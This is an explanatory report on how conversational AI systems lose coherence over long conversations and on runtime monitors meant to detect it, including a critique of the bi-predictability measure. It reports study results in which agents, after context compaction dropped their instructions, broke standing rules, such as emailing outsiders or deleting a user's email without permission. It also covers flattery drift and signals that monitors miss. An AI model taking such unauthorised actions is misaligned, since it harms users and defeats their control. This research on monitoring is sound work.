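# Runtime self-monitoring in conversational AI: signals of lost coherence and their use in regulating behaviour

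## What would it mean for a conversational system to monitor itself?

Runtime self-monitoring means that a system measures its own behaviour while people are using it and has access to the results. In conversational AI, the system is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one fragment (a token) after another, together with the software that assembles its input and passes on its output. The behaviour of interest is whether the conversation as a whole remains coherent after ten or fifty exchanges. A system that could measure this reliably might detect a conversation going wrong and correct it, for instance by asking the user a question or starting afresh from a summary. The measures come largely from information theory, and the account of self-correction comes from the theory of feedback.

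An invented conversation shows the kind of failure at issue. A woman tells a model that she is organising a retirement lunch for twelve guests, with £300 to spend and a guest of honour who eats no meat. The model suggests three vegetarian menus. She chooses one, asks what she can cook the day before, and gets a sensible schedule. In her third message she says her oven is small, and the model suggests serving more of the food cold. She asks for cold dishes and gets an attractive list that includes a ham terrine. She doesn't notice the ham and asks for a shopping list. The model sorts it neatly by aisle but gives quantities for six people instead of twelve. In her sixth message she asks whether it all stays within the budget, and the model replies with four clear paragraphs on setting a household's monthly food budget.

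A turn is one user message and the model's reply, so this conversation has lasted six turns. The context is all the text the model receives when it writes a reply, including any standing instructions and the earlier messages from both sides. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) gives a formula for this, simplified here as rₖ = LLM(p₁ r₁ p₂ r₂ … pₖ). The k-th reply is a function of every earlier prompt p and reply r, joined end to end, plus the newest prompt. The model's own replies are therefore part of its later input. Once the fourth reply had named a ham terrine, that mention was in the context as plain text, with the same status as the mention of the guest who eats no meat.

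The twelve guests and the £300 were still in the context at the sixth turn. In larger systems, the surrounding software can also lose text as it selects, shortens and routes what the model receives. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) describes pipelines that lose information in this way "while every component still reports success". With or without such losses, what happened to the lunch is called drift, a gradual departure over many turns from the goal, the instructions or the established course of a conversation. The ham is the first outright error, but the move to cold food one turn earlier led up to it, and no turn before the last looks like a breakdown.

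### Good replies in a failing conversation

A grader who saw only the sixth reply would find little wrong with it. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a study of speech systems that listen and talk at the same time, uses two separate scores for this reason. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) reads one minute of the assistant's speech by itself and rates its fluency from 1 to 5, with full marks for sensible English "even if unrelated to the user". A second rating compares that minute with what the user was saying. Confusingly, the study calls the fluency rating "coherence". Fluency is a property of a single reply, whereas interaction-level coherence is the degree to which each message in a conversation depends on, and fits, the messages before it.

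The budget reply would score high on fluency and low on fit. The shopping list would probably score high on both, because it answers the latest request and the number it contradicts appeared four turns earlier.

It therefore matters how much of the earlier conversation a measure takes into account. *MT-PingEval* (2026), a set of collaborative games in which the players hold private information, defines coherence as keeping focus on the overall goal. But it measures coherence with Centering Theory, a linguistic framework that tracks how people and things enter, stay in and leave the focus of neighbouring utterances. Abrupt changes of focus generally go with poorer coherence. The lunch conversation has few of them before turn six, as it moves from menu to schedule to cold dishes to shopping list. A measure of links between neighbouring utterances can easily miss such a slow departure from the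 goal.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) offers more practical signs. The researchers wrote the user's side of every conversation in advance, so they had to check whether those messages still made sense after the model's actual replies. They looked for user messages that ignored a direct question, contradicted something already established, or presupposed something the model had never said. The same signs apply to the model's replies. The budget reply ignores a direct question, and the list for six contradicts an established fact.

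A model's skill at a task is a poor guide to its coherence in conversation. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tested 11 models, from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), by having each one write the user's next message. The results of this test, a probe of what the paper calls interaction awareness, varied independently of task accuracy. Assistants seldom have to write the user's lines, so this is indirect evidence about ordinary conversations, but it counts against using benchmark scores to judge coherence. Coherence doesn't guarantee correctness either. Hafez and colleagues point out that a pipeline can stay structurally coherent while doing the wrong task. For example, a model could keep planning for twelve guests across fifty turns and still give the wrong cooking time for every dish.

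Runtime monitoring also differs from testing before release, which runs the model on prepared questions or simulated conversations, usually with known answers, to measure how often it fails on average. A runtime monitor measures the one conversation in progress, without an answer key, and has to produce its result in time to be useful. Hafez and colleagues compare what existing methods need and what they may miss. Benchmarks need labelled answers and can miss drift outside the tested task. Rule checkers miss any problem that no declared rule covers. A rule against meat would have caught the terrine but not the wrong number of guests. Monitors fitted to past healthy behaviour need a sample of that behaviour and may fail in conditions the sample left out. The method Hafez and colleagues propose takes the chain of prompt, reply and next prompt as its unit. It needs no labels, but it does not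 show whether the answer is right.

### Where a signal can come from

The visible text is the most accessible source. A program can count words, compare messages for similarity, or have an LLM judge the transcript. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate text monitor. A language model sorts each utterance into one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising or revising. An ordinary program then updates a map of what each claim depends on and whether it still holds. A proposed reply passes if every claim it depends on, directly or indirectly, still holds. A reply with no matching record fails.

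The tracing step doesn't need another call to a language model, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the map. In one test, where 35 to 40% of the facts in a stream were later replaced, the verifier raised accuracy on simple questions from a range of 0.46–0.95 across models to 0.94–0.98. Those results used the benchmark's structured list of changes. When a language model had to extract the changes from raw text, the verifier still outperformed a system that only retrieved relevant passages. This is evidence that the map helps models answer questions about revised facts, a narrower task than detecting lost coherence.

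A second source is the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the context on the way to the next token. A monitor can record them and look for patterns that accompany drift, typically with a small classifier trained on examples. This requires access to the running model, which customers who rent it over the internet usually lack. He et al. argue that a runtime check must inspect either the network or the state of the conversation. They chose the conversation, partly because formal verification of transformers (the network design behind current language models) faces severe complexity barriers. That objection doesn't apply to statistical monitoring of activations, which offers much weaker guarantees than a proof but takes much less computation.

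The remaining source is the model's own report. The software can prompt the model to report whether it is still on task, or the model can attach a confidence to its answer. Confidence given while the model is still producing the answer is called in-situ confidence. These reports need no special access, but their weakness is that the same network produces both the reply and the assessment of it, using the same muddled context.

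These sources count as self-monitoring in different senses, and the literature uses the term loosely. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) make self-monitoring one of their conditions for intelligence and argue that current language models fail it because none computes the quality of its own interaction. They propose adding a separate program, the Information Digital Twin, so strictly speaking one program monitors another. The twin receives copies of the messages and calculates bi-predictability, which is the information shared between context, reply and next prompt as a fraction of their summed entropies.

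It is more useful to define self-monitoring more widely, as runtime monitoring whose result is available to the system itself, whether the model or an attached program computes it. A number counts if it reaches the software that writes the next prompt, but not if it only appears on an engineer's dashboard. Text signals are "self" only in this sense, since anyone with the transcript could compute them. Activation signals originate inside the model, although an outside program normally reads them. The model does the monitoring only when it gives a self-report, and even then it may be judging the transcript much as an outsider would, with no special access to its own workings.

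### From signal to correction

A monitoring signal has no effect until something acts on it. Regulation is a change in the system's behaviour in response to such a signal. It takes four steps: measure, compare the measurement with a reference, decide whether the difference calls for action, and act. The action affects the next measurement, which closes the loop. Peter Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes negative feedback in much the same way: a mechanism receives information about the result of its own action, calculates a correction from the distance to a goal, and acts to reduce that distance.

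The standard example is the house thermostat, which Norbert Wiener used in *Cybernetics* (1948) to illustrate a feedback chain with no person in it. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting on the dial, and increases or cuts the flow of fuel. *The Birth of Cybernetics* notes that thermostats and steam-engine governors are older than cybernetics. In the 1940s and 1950s, Wiener, W. Ross Ashby and the other founders of the field added a general account of such loops in machines and living things.

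Conversation is harder to regulate than room temperature because there is no agreed setting for how strongly one message should depend on the last. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that one of their own measures has no universal healthy value, so a monitor can only compare a conversation with that conversation's established pattern. A monitor that checks finished replies also reacts late, as a thermostat does after the room has cooled, so the user has already seen a faulty reply by the time the signal changes. Wiener warned that a badly designed thermostat can send the temperature into violent oscillation. A monitor that restarted the conversation at every small fluctuation could do something similar, if each restart disturbed the signal enough to trigger another.

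Researchers have so far found it easier to measure signals of lost coherence than to use them to regulate behaviour. The architecture in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* includes every step from measurement to action, with a component that would filter the model's input or hold back its output when the signal left its normal range, but Hafez and colleagues only specified this component and did not test it.

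### Uncertainty in bits

Several of the proposed signals rest on four quantities from information theory, and a pair of coins is enough to define them. The first coin, X, is fair. A device then sets the second coin, Y, to match the first nine times in ten and to show the opposite face otherwise. The probabilities of the four outcomes are:

| | Y heads | Y tails |
|---|---|---|
| X heads | 0.45 | 0.05 |
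| X tails | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a variable, measured in bits. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over all the values X can take. If X is a fair coin, H(X) is 1 bit. Y is also heads half the time overall, so H(Y) is 1 bit too.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. Once the first coin is known, the odds for the second are 90:10, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing X: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It is symmetrical, so the second coin gives as much information about the first. The lecture notes *Shannon Entropy and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* add that mutual information is zero only when the two variables are independent.

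Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, q, lies from another, p. The formula is D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), and *Relative Entropy and Mutual Information* explains it as the inefficiency of assuming q when the truth is p. Suppose someone believes the two coins are unrelated and gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 0.25. The divergence of that belief from the table is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or 0.531 bits. This equals the mutual information, which is by definition the divergence between the actual joint probabilities and those the variables would have if they were unrelated. Exchanging p and q gives 0.737 bits, so divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

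In a conversation, X might be a feature of the user's message and Y a feature of the reply, such as which words occur or which group of similar messages each belongs to. Mutual information then measures coupling, the statistical dependence between successive messages. For the comparison step, a monitor can measure the divergence between the word frequencies of recent turns and those of earlier ones. The coin example also shows a limit of mutual information, which would still be 0.531 bits if the device showed the opposite face nine times in ten. Similarly, replies that reliably contradict the user can be as tightly coupled to the user's messages as replies that reliably agree.

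### Detections and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a monitor works once its alarm threshold is set. The detection rate is the share of real problems it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of turns without a problem that it flags anyway. Suppose 50 turns out of 1,000 have lost coherence. A monitor that flags 40 of them has a detection rate of 80%, and if it also flags 19 of the other 950, its false-alarm rate is 2%. Neither figure means much alone, since a monitor that flags every turn detects every problem. Hafez and colleagues say they have evaluated neither rate for the measures in their paper on structural drift.

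Measuring either rate also requires someone to decide which turns really failed, which is laborious. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* used a language model to screen 750 scripted user messages from 30 conversations, and the first author then reviewed the ones it flagged. The review could remove false alarms, but the reviewer never saw any jarring messages the model had missed, so the detection rate is unknown.

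## How do conversations with language models lose coherence?

Setting tasks with known answers is one way to avoid disputes over which conversations failed. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, which normally give a model the whole instruction at once, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed turn by turn. Most later work starts from this experiment, although it measures task success, which is only indirect evidence about coherence.

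### Splitting an instruction across turns

In one of the arithmetic problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. The split version has five pieces. The first contains only the question of how long until he is ready, and the others add, in order, the snowball fight, the hourly rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably say three hours, but the right answer is five because melting cuts the net rate to 12 an hour.

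A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It could see all the pieces of the request, and each turn it revealed at most one, choosing whichever best fitted the last reply and rewording it. The software scored every complete answer the assistant offered. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out, so the assistant often had several chances, where an ordinary test allows one. Nobody told the assistant that the opening request was incomplete.

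Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in three settings, more than 200,000 conversations in all. These are the scores, out of 100, for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study:

| Task | What the model had to write | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | a query in SQL, a database language | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
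| Actions | commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Data-to-text | a caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math | the answer to a word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summary | a summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The control setting put all the pieces in one message. The score across all 15 models was then 95.1% of the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss. When the pieces were spread over several turns, the score was only 61% of the original, a relative fall of 39%, which is the paper's headline figure. The paper's introduction also describes the fall as 25 percentage points, from 90% to 65%.

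Laban and colleagues used the ten repeats to separate peak ability from consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. On average, a model's best and worst runs on the same split instruction were about 50 points apart.

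This separation is imperfect. In four of the six tasks, each answer scores either 0 or 100, so any problem that a model solves in two to eight of its ten attempts gets the maximum on both measures. A model whose chance of success fell from 100% to 60% on every problem would show almost no loss of aptitude. Still, the same instruction led to success in some conversations and failure in others, which can't be seen in an average score.

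Splitting an instruction into more pieces made little difference. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received 31 of the instructions in two to eight pieces, and they already did worse with two. Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice didn't help much either. At minimum randomness, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 on the original instructions and about 30 on the split ones. The exception was a seventh task, translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. Neither of the two models tested lost any quality, probably because a model can translate each pair of sentences more or less independently. The problem seems to arise when a new piece of information changes the whole answer.

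Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem, because the simulated user always supplied everything by the last turn and never strayed from the task or gave up. They may be right, but revealing one small fact per message is an unusual way to make a request, and the experiment included no creative writing.

### What newer experiments have found

Studies from 2026 still find the effect, though it no longer looks uniform. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced it on open models, including two from the original list, with drops of at least 31%. A round of self-training then closed 75 to 100% of the gap, but the smallest model became somewhat worse at complete instructions. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested five models and all of them got worse, but ranking them by performance on complete instructions gave a different order from ranking them by how much they lost.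 Losses on table captions were similar across models, while those on code and arithmetic varied much more.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extended the test to systems that look up documents before they answer. Some performed worse as soon as the question was reworded as conversational clues, even before the clues were split across turns. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. So rewording, a minor factor in the original experiment, can considerably reduce performance in a system that has to search.

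Two further studies used conversations closer to ordinary use. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59.0 on follow-ups, while the weaker GPT-4o went from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this comparison is less controlled than one that holds the task fixed. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models each worked through 542 programming tasks whose requirements changed over eight turns. In 40 to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked earlier stopped working, and later turns rarely fixed it. Something similar happened with the retirement lunch, where the model answered each new request but broke an old one.

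Coherence does not always decay over a conversation. At least one model in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* kept nearly all of its single-turn performance over multiple turns, and other experiments have found drift that levels off.

### Early guesses and crowded-out messages

Laban and colleagues searched their logs for causes. In the code and arithmetic tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. They think that a model answering early fills the gaps with assumptions, which then stay in the context and compete with what the user says later. The answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even among fully correct programs, those from split conversations were 27% longer than those from complete instructions, as though the model had patched its old attempt instead of starting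 again.

The timing figures show only a correlation, but another test in the study supports the same explanation. At the end of a split conversation, the simulated user restated every piece in a single message. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6 over four tasks, up from 59.1. It scored 90.9 when given the same pieces with no earlier conversation. The last message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier text, including wrong answers, seems to have caused the 14-point gap. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others despite doing more computation before each reply, and their replies were a third longer on average.

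Recent text can also outweigh older text that is still in the context. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at every turn, and the model's citations showed which turns it had drawn on. By the eighth summary, 20% of citations went to documents from the latest turn and 8% each to those from the second and third turns. If the model had cited every turn equally, each would have received about 12%. The model also favoured documents from the first turn, so it cited those from the middle of the conversation least.

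Users had noticed something similar. Willison (2025) recorded a comment on the forum Hacker News that coined the term "context rot" for output that worsens as the context fills with distractions and dead ends. The commenter's remedy was to ask the model for a summary of the conversation and start a new conversation from it.

### What a summary leaves out

When the context nears the model's limit, much of the software around language models now automatically replaces the older messages with a summary written by a model. Engineers call this compaction. *Harness Engineering* (2026) studied the source code of eleven coding agents (programs that let a model write and run code over many steps) and found that seven compact at a set threshold.

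In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how compaction affects a standing rule. Each session opened with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. A program inspected the command the model issued, so grading needed no judge. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, and two models reached 59%. Models that never saw a rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time.

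The contents of the summary account for most of this. In 81 compacted sessions that Chen examined more closely, models broke none of the rules that the summary had kept and 40% of those it had left out. Chen also had models act on summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it acted on its own summaries and in 53% when it acted on summaries by DeepSeek-V4. How well a model apparently follows rules can therefore depend on which model wrote the summary. Length was not the cause here, as GLM-5.1 broke no rules in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. That context is short by current standards, though, and Chen cites work by Gamage (2026) in which prohibitions did weaken as conversations grew longer.

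A reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's email prompted *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study's agent was instructed to suggest messages for deletion but wait until told before deleting any. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted email without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction to wait. Having the user repeat the instruction in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13.

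Wang and colleagues measured how often such instructions disappear by inserting 15 of them, one at a time, into contexts of about 100,000 tokens and having a range of summarisers compact the result. On average, 17% survived. Survival was lowest in chat histories, at about 1%, but that figure may be a poor guide to one long conversation. The researchers built each history by joining some 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so an instruction from the first may look out of date by the last. In a more convincing test, which used 126 constraints that occurred naturally in reports of software faults, no method kept more than 28.6%. Survival was far higher in shorter contexts. At 10,000 tokens, the best summarisers kept roughly 90% of the instructions on one set of agent records.

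Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the compaction prompt from Anthropic's Claude Code to halve the length of 20 coding agents' instruction files five times in succession. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10% remained. The single-round figure is uncertain, because the paper's limitations section gives a range of 19 to 42% for four model families at the same compression. Chen's 30% also needs caution, because the summaries had a deliberately tight word limit. When Chen varied the limit from 300 words down to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

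Summarisers can drop rules even when told to keep them. Zerhoudi and colleagues' prompt already told the summariser to keep every safety rule word for word. Such requests are not unusual, and the baseline prompt in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) also lists user constraints among the things to preserve. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt specifically to preserve constraints, but it still kept fewer than 40% of those in the chat histories. A separate small model that copied constraints into a list outside the summary kept over 90%.

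The effect on behaviour can be much smaller than the loss of text. Zerhoudi and colleagues gave a model 200 medical scenarios with drug warnings. Compaction by Sonnet preserved 81% of the warnings, yet the model chose the right action in 92.5% of scenarios, compared with 96.5% with the full text. Presumably it could often identify the danger without the warning. Chen's results fit that explanation. Violations rose by 50 points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing personal data.

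Compaction may barely change ordinary task scores. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 solved 73.9% of a set of programming problems with its full context and 73.3% when the software compacted the context at 32,000 tokens. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that compaction changed little for the stronger data-analysis agents, but the rate of long repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23% in one weaker group. A developer who tracked only the success rate could easily conclude that compaction was harmless.

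### What has drifted, and what might detect it

Hafez and colleagues distinguish structural drift, a change in how strongly messages depend on each other, from drift in meaning and from failure at the task. For choosing a signal, it is more useful to ask whether the conversation has lost facts the task depends on, instructions for carrying it out, or the persona (manner and character) the model had at the start. The matches between signals and losses below are plausible but unproven, since none of the compaction studies tested a coherence signal.

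The twelve guests and the £300 are task information. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) notes that summaries tend to discard exact numbers and exceptions before general patterns, so a summary might keep "a retirement lunch on a budget" and lose both figures. A measure of coupling between neighbouring messages could detect the reply about monthly household budgets but would probably miss the shopping list for six. Detecting that error requires comparing replies with a record of established facts, like the map of claims built by He and colleagues. The model's confidence might also help, if it fell when a needed fact was missing. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) proposes testing whether confidence falls in this way after compaction, and whether a method can identify what it has dropped. It reports that no existing benchmark tests either.

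The rule against meat is what Wang and colleagues call a side constraint, an instruction whose removal leaves the goal unchanged but makes different actions acceptable. Its loss is harder to detect from the flow of the conversation, because a reply can break the rule and still be fluent and closely tied to the request, as when an agent emails an outside lawyer because a user asked it to. A checker that keeps its own copy of the rule and compares each reply or command against it is more promising.

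When a model neglects a fact or instruction that is still in its context, its activations may carry some trace of the neglect, and a direct question may prompt the model to recall it. Once compaction has replaced the text with a summary, there may be no trace left to detect. *KVMem* (2026) points out that a summarising function C can produce the same summary from two different histories, so that C(H₁) = C(H₂). Suppose one user forbade deletions, another never mentioned them, and both conversations end up with the same summary. The model then receives identical input in both cases, so neither its activations nor its self-report can reveal that one user's rule is missing. A monitor would need access to the original history to detect the loss.

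A monitor that strictly followed Hafez and colleagues' definition of closure could pass a summary with the rule missing. Closure is the condition that what one stage returns is what the next stage receives, and a monitor tests it by comparing the text on the two sides of a handover. But the definition includes deliberate compaction in the transformation expected at that point, so information that the summary removes by design does not count as a fault.

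A model's persona can change even when no facts or instructions are missing from the text. The model may become more flattering, for example, or colder. Researchers at Penn State and MIT who studied excessive agreement suggested that chatbots could detect when they agree too much and flag those replies. Activations are a promising signal because a persona may correspond to a measurable pattern inside the network, and simple statistics of wording might detect a marked shift in tone. Coupling could mislead, because a model that increasingly echoes its user produces replies that are easier to predict from the user's messages. A monitor that treats weak links between messages as a sign of lost coherence might therefore score the conversation as healthier than before.

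## Can token statistics show that a conversation is breaking down?

A monitor that only counted tokens would be easier to run than almost any other, because it would need no access to the network, no second language model and no record of established facts. In February 2026, Hafez and colleagues proposed such a measure, bi-predictability, and by March they had reported in detail that it detected every type of disruption they introduced into a set of test conversations. The formula is sound, but the way they applied it to text leaves serious doubt about what it detected.

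### Older yardsticks

One popular method for scoring the coherence of text, the entity grid, is a table with a row for each turn and a column for each person or thing the speakers mention. Each cell shows whether that person or thing appears in the turn and, if so, whether it is a subject, an object or something else. In coherent text, mentions carry over from row to row in regular patterns, which a program can learn from examples. *Coherence Models for Dialogue* (Cervone, Stepanov and Riccardi, 2018) gives a simple case where the method fails. One speaker asks "Do you have dogs?" and the other responds by asking the average height of dogs. The exchange looks coherent because both turns mention dogs, but the first question goes unanswered.

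Cervone and colleagues therefore added dialogue acts, which are labels for what a speaker is doing, such as asking a yes-or-no question or making a statement. They tested whether a program could tell a real conversation from a copy with its turns shuffled. On recorded telephone calls, the program chose correctly 65% of the time using the entity grid and 99.8% of the time using only the sequence of dialogue acts. Finding the right place for a single displaced turn was much harder, and the program succeeded in 45% of cases using dialogue acts. Drift is subtler than either kind of reordering, because every message is in its original position and most fit the messages around them.

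A newer approach converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. *ConvoDrift* (2026) is a set of conversations in which the style of the replies changes on request while the meaning stays the same. Neighbouring replies had an average similarity of 0.90, and the last reply scored 0.85 against the first. These scores correctly reflect the unchanged meaning, but they suggest that a monitor based on similarity could easily miss a change of persona.

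LLM judges can assess almost anything a developer asks about, but they agree with people only moderately on coherence. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compared a judge's ratings with people's ratings of 360 conversations with coding agents. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. The judge was better at ranking whole systems, and agreed with people on 84.3% of the pairs that people had rated clearly differently. *ToolTurns* (2026) found a similar kappa, 0.53, across five aspects of dialogue quality. Its quality scores also ranked models quite differently from their task completion rates. Averaging over hundreds of conversations hides a judge's individual mistakes, but a runtime monitor must rely on a single conversation.

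### Bi-predictability

Hafez and colleagues borrow their notation from the study of machines that act on their surroundings. S is the state a system observes, A is its action and S′ is the state that results. In a conversation, S is the context, A is the model's reply and S′ is the user's next prompt. Bi-predictability is

P = MI(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

The numerator is the mutual information between the next prompt and the combined context and reply. P is 0 if the next prompt has nothing to do with the context and reply, and it rises as either becomes easier to predict from the other.

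Forward uncertainty, Hf = H(S′|S,A), is how unpredictable the next prompt still is once the context and reply are known. Backward uncertainty, Hb = H(S,A|S′), is how hard it is to work out the context and reply from the next prompt. The difference, ΔH = Hf − Hb, is supposed to locate a fault. High forward uncertainty would mean that the user has become hard to predict, and high backward uncertainty would mean that many different histories could have led to the same prompt.

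The Information Digital Twin, the attached program that computes these numbers, also estimates their normal range from the early part of the interaction. It flags values above or below that range, because Hafez and colleagues interpret a fall in P as confusion and a rise as fixation. They compare the design to the thalamus, a brain region that receives copies of sensory signals and motor commands, but they do not claim that the thalamus computes anything like P.

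The twin's practical advantage is that it needs less computation than an LLM judge. In conversations of 58,000 to 94,000 tokens, a judge has to reread the transcript at every turn, whereas the twin only updates a table of counts. Hafez and colleagues suggest using P to monitor every conversation and running a judge only when P changes, which would be sensible if P responded to the right things.

### The ceiling of one half

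P cannot exceed 1/2. Two variables can't share more information than either one contains, so the numerator is at most H(S′) and at most H(S,A), the joint entropy of context and reply. That joint entropy is at most H(S) + H(A). The numerator is therefore no larger than the smaller of H(S) + H(A) and H(S′), and the denominator is their sum. The smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum, so P ≤ 1/2.

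Hafez and colleagues went further and argued that a system that chooses its actions can never reach this ceiling, because action adds degrees of freedom that the system has to maintain. The examples below, which are this report's analysis and not theirs, suggest that such a system can reach it. In each, S is a fair coin flip, A is an action with two equally common options, and the outcome S′ records both S and A completely.

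| How the action relates to the state | H(S) | H(A) | H(S′) | Shared information | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Matches it nine times in ten | 1 | 1 | 1.469 | 1.469 | 0.42 |
| Always matches it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

When the action is independent of the state, it is free and contributes a full bit to the outcome, and P still reaches 1/2. When the action always matches the state, S, A and S′ are effectively three copies of one bit, so the system has no freedom and P falls to 1/3. The highest value P can take is 1 / (2 + I(S;A)/H(S,A)), where I(S;A) is the information that state and action share, so this maximum is higher when the action is freer.

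Hafez and colleagues could reply that the free coin isn't an agent by their definition, which requires that the state not fully determine the action, that the action affect the outcome, and that ΔH differ from zero. The free coin meets the first two requirements, but its ΔH is zero. However, P can equal 1/2 only when Hf and Hb are both zero, so requiring a nonzero ΔH excludes that ceiling by definition. A nonzero ΔH is also a strange test of agency, because ΔH is the difference between two entropies, H(S′) − H(S,A), and would be the same if the outcome had no connection with the earlier state and action.

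The claim later changed. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) attributes the lower ceiling to action that depends on observation, and a later abstract by Hafez and colleagues calls the effect an "informational agency penalty". This version is mathematically correct, since any dependence between S and A lowers the ceiling, but the dependence doesn't require an agent. If S is the temperature of a room and A is the reading on a perfect thermometer, the ceiling is 1/3 because the denominator includes the same information twice.

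Measured values seemed to support the theory. Hafez and colleagues reported a P of 0.33 for a simulated running robot and 0.275 for dialogue, compared with 0.48 for a double pendulum, which takes no actions. They concluded that agency pulls P down towards one third. The robot's value, at least, could instead be an artefact of how the probabilities were estimated, though this is again this report's own analysis. Suppose a program estimates probabilities by counting how often each value occurs in a window of n steps, and no value of S, A or S′ occurs twice. Each value then has an estimated probability of 1/n, so each variable has an estimated entropy of log₂ n. Every combination of values is also unique, so the joint entropies are log₂ n as well. The numerator is log₂ n + log₂ n − log₂ n and the denominator is 3 log₂ n, so P is exactly 1/3, even if the values are random numbers.

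The robot's windows held 300 steps, and each observation combined 17 measurements, so exact repeats may have been rare. Some must have occurred, because the reported ΔH of −0.56 would otherwise have been zero. Shuffling the outcomes within each window and recalculating P could show how much this matters. If P stayed near 1/3, it would reflect the shortage of repeats rather than the robot's interaction with its surroundings. Hafez and colleagues leave a systematic check of window lengths and bin sizes to future work.

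### A student and three teachers

For the dialogue experiment, Hafez and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, talk to three larger ones: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The larger models, called "teachers", stood in for the user by asking questions, which the small "student" model answered in at most 150 tokens. The conversations ran for 85 to 200 turns and totalled 4,574 turns across 34 combinations of test, teacher and generation settings.

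In most of the tests, the conversation ran undisturbed, with different styles of questioning. In the other three, a scripted message of about 40 words replaced the teacher's prompt at turns 31, 46, 61, 76 and 91. One used contradictions ("That doesn't sound right..."), one used changes of topic, and one used non sequiturs such as a remark about yesterday's sandwich. The first 30 turns of each conversation served as its baseline.

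The researchers also scored the conversations in two established ways. A small embedding model measured the similarity between messages, and GPT-4o-mini rated each of the student's replies from 1 to 7 for relevance, coherence and helpfulness. P, embedding similarity and the GPT-4o-mini ratings all detected every disruption. P had a statistically significant correlation with embedding similarity in 29 of the 34 combinations (85%), but with the ratings in only 15 (44%).

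These results would be encouraging if P measured how well the next prompt followed from the conversation. Whether P measured this depends on how the researchers calculated it.

### Counts without pairs

Estimating the mutual information between two variables requires observations of both together. If two coins are tossed together repeatedly, separate tallies of 500 heads each don't show how the coins are related, because the tallies would be the same whether the coins always match, never match or are independent. A conversation poses the same problem, since each turn has only one context, one reply and one next prompt, with no repeated pairs from which to estimate a joint distribution.

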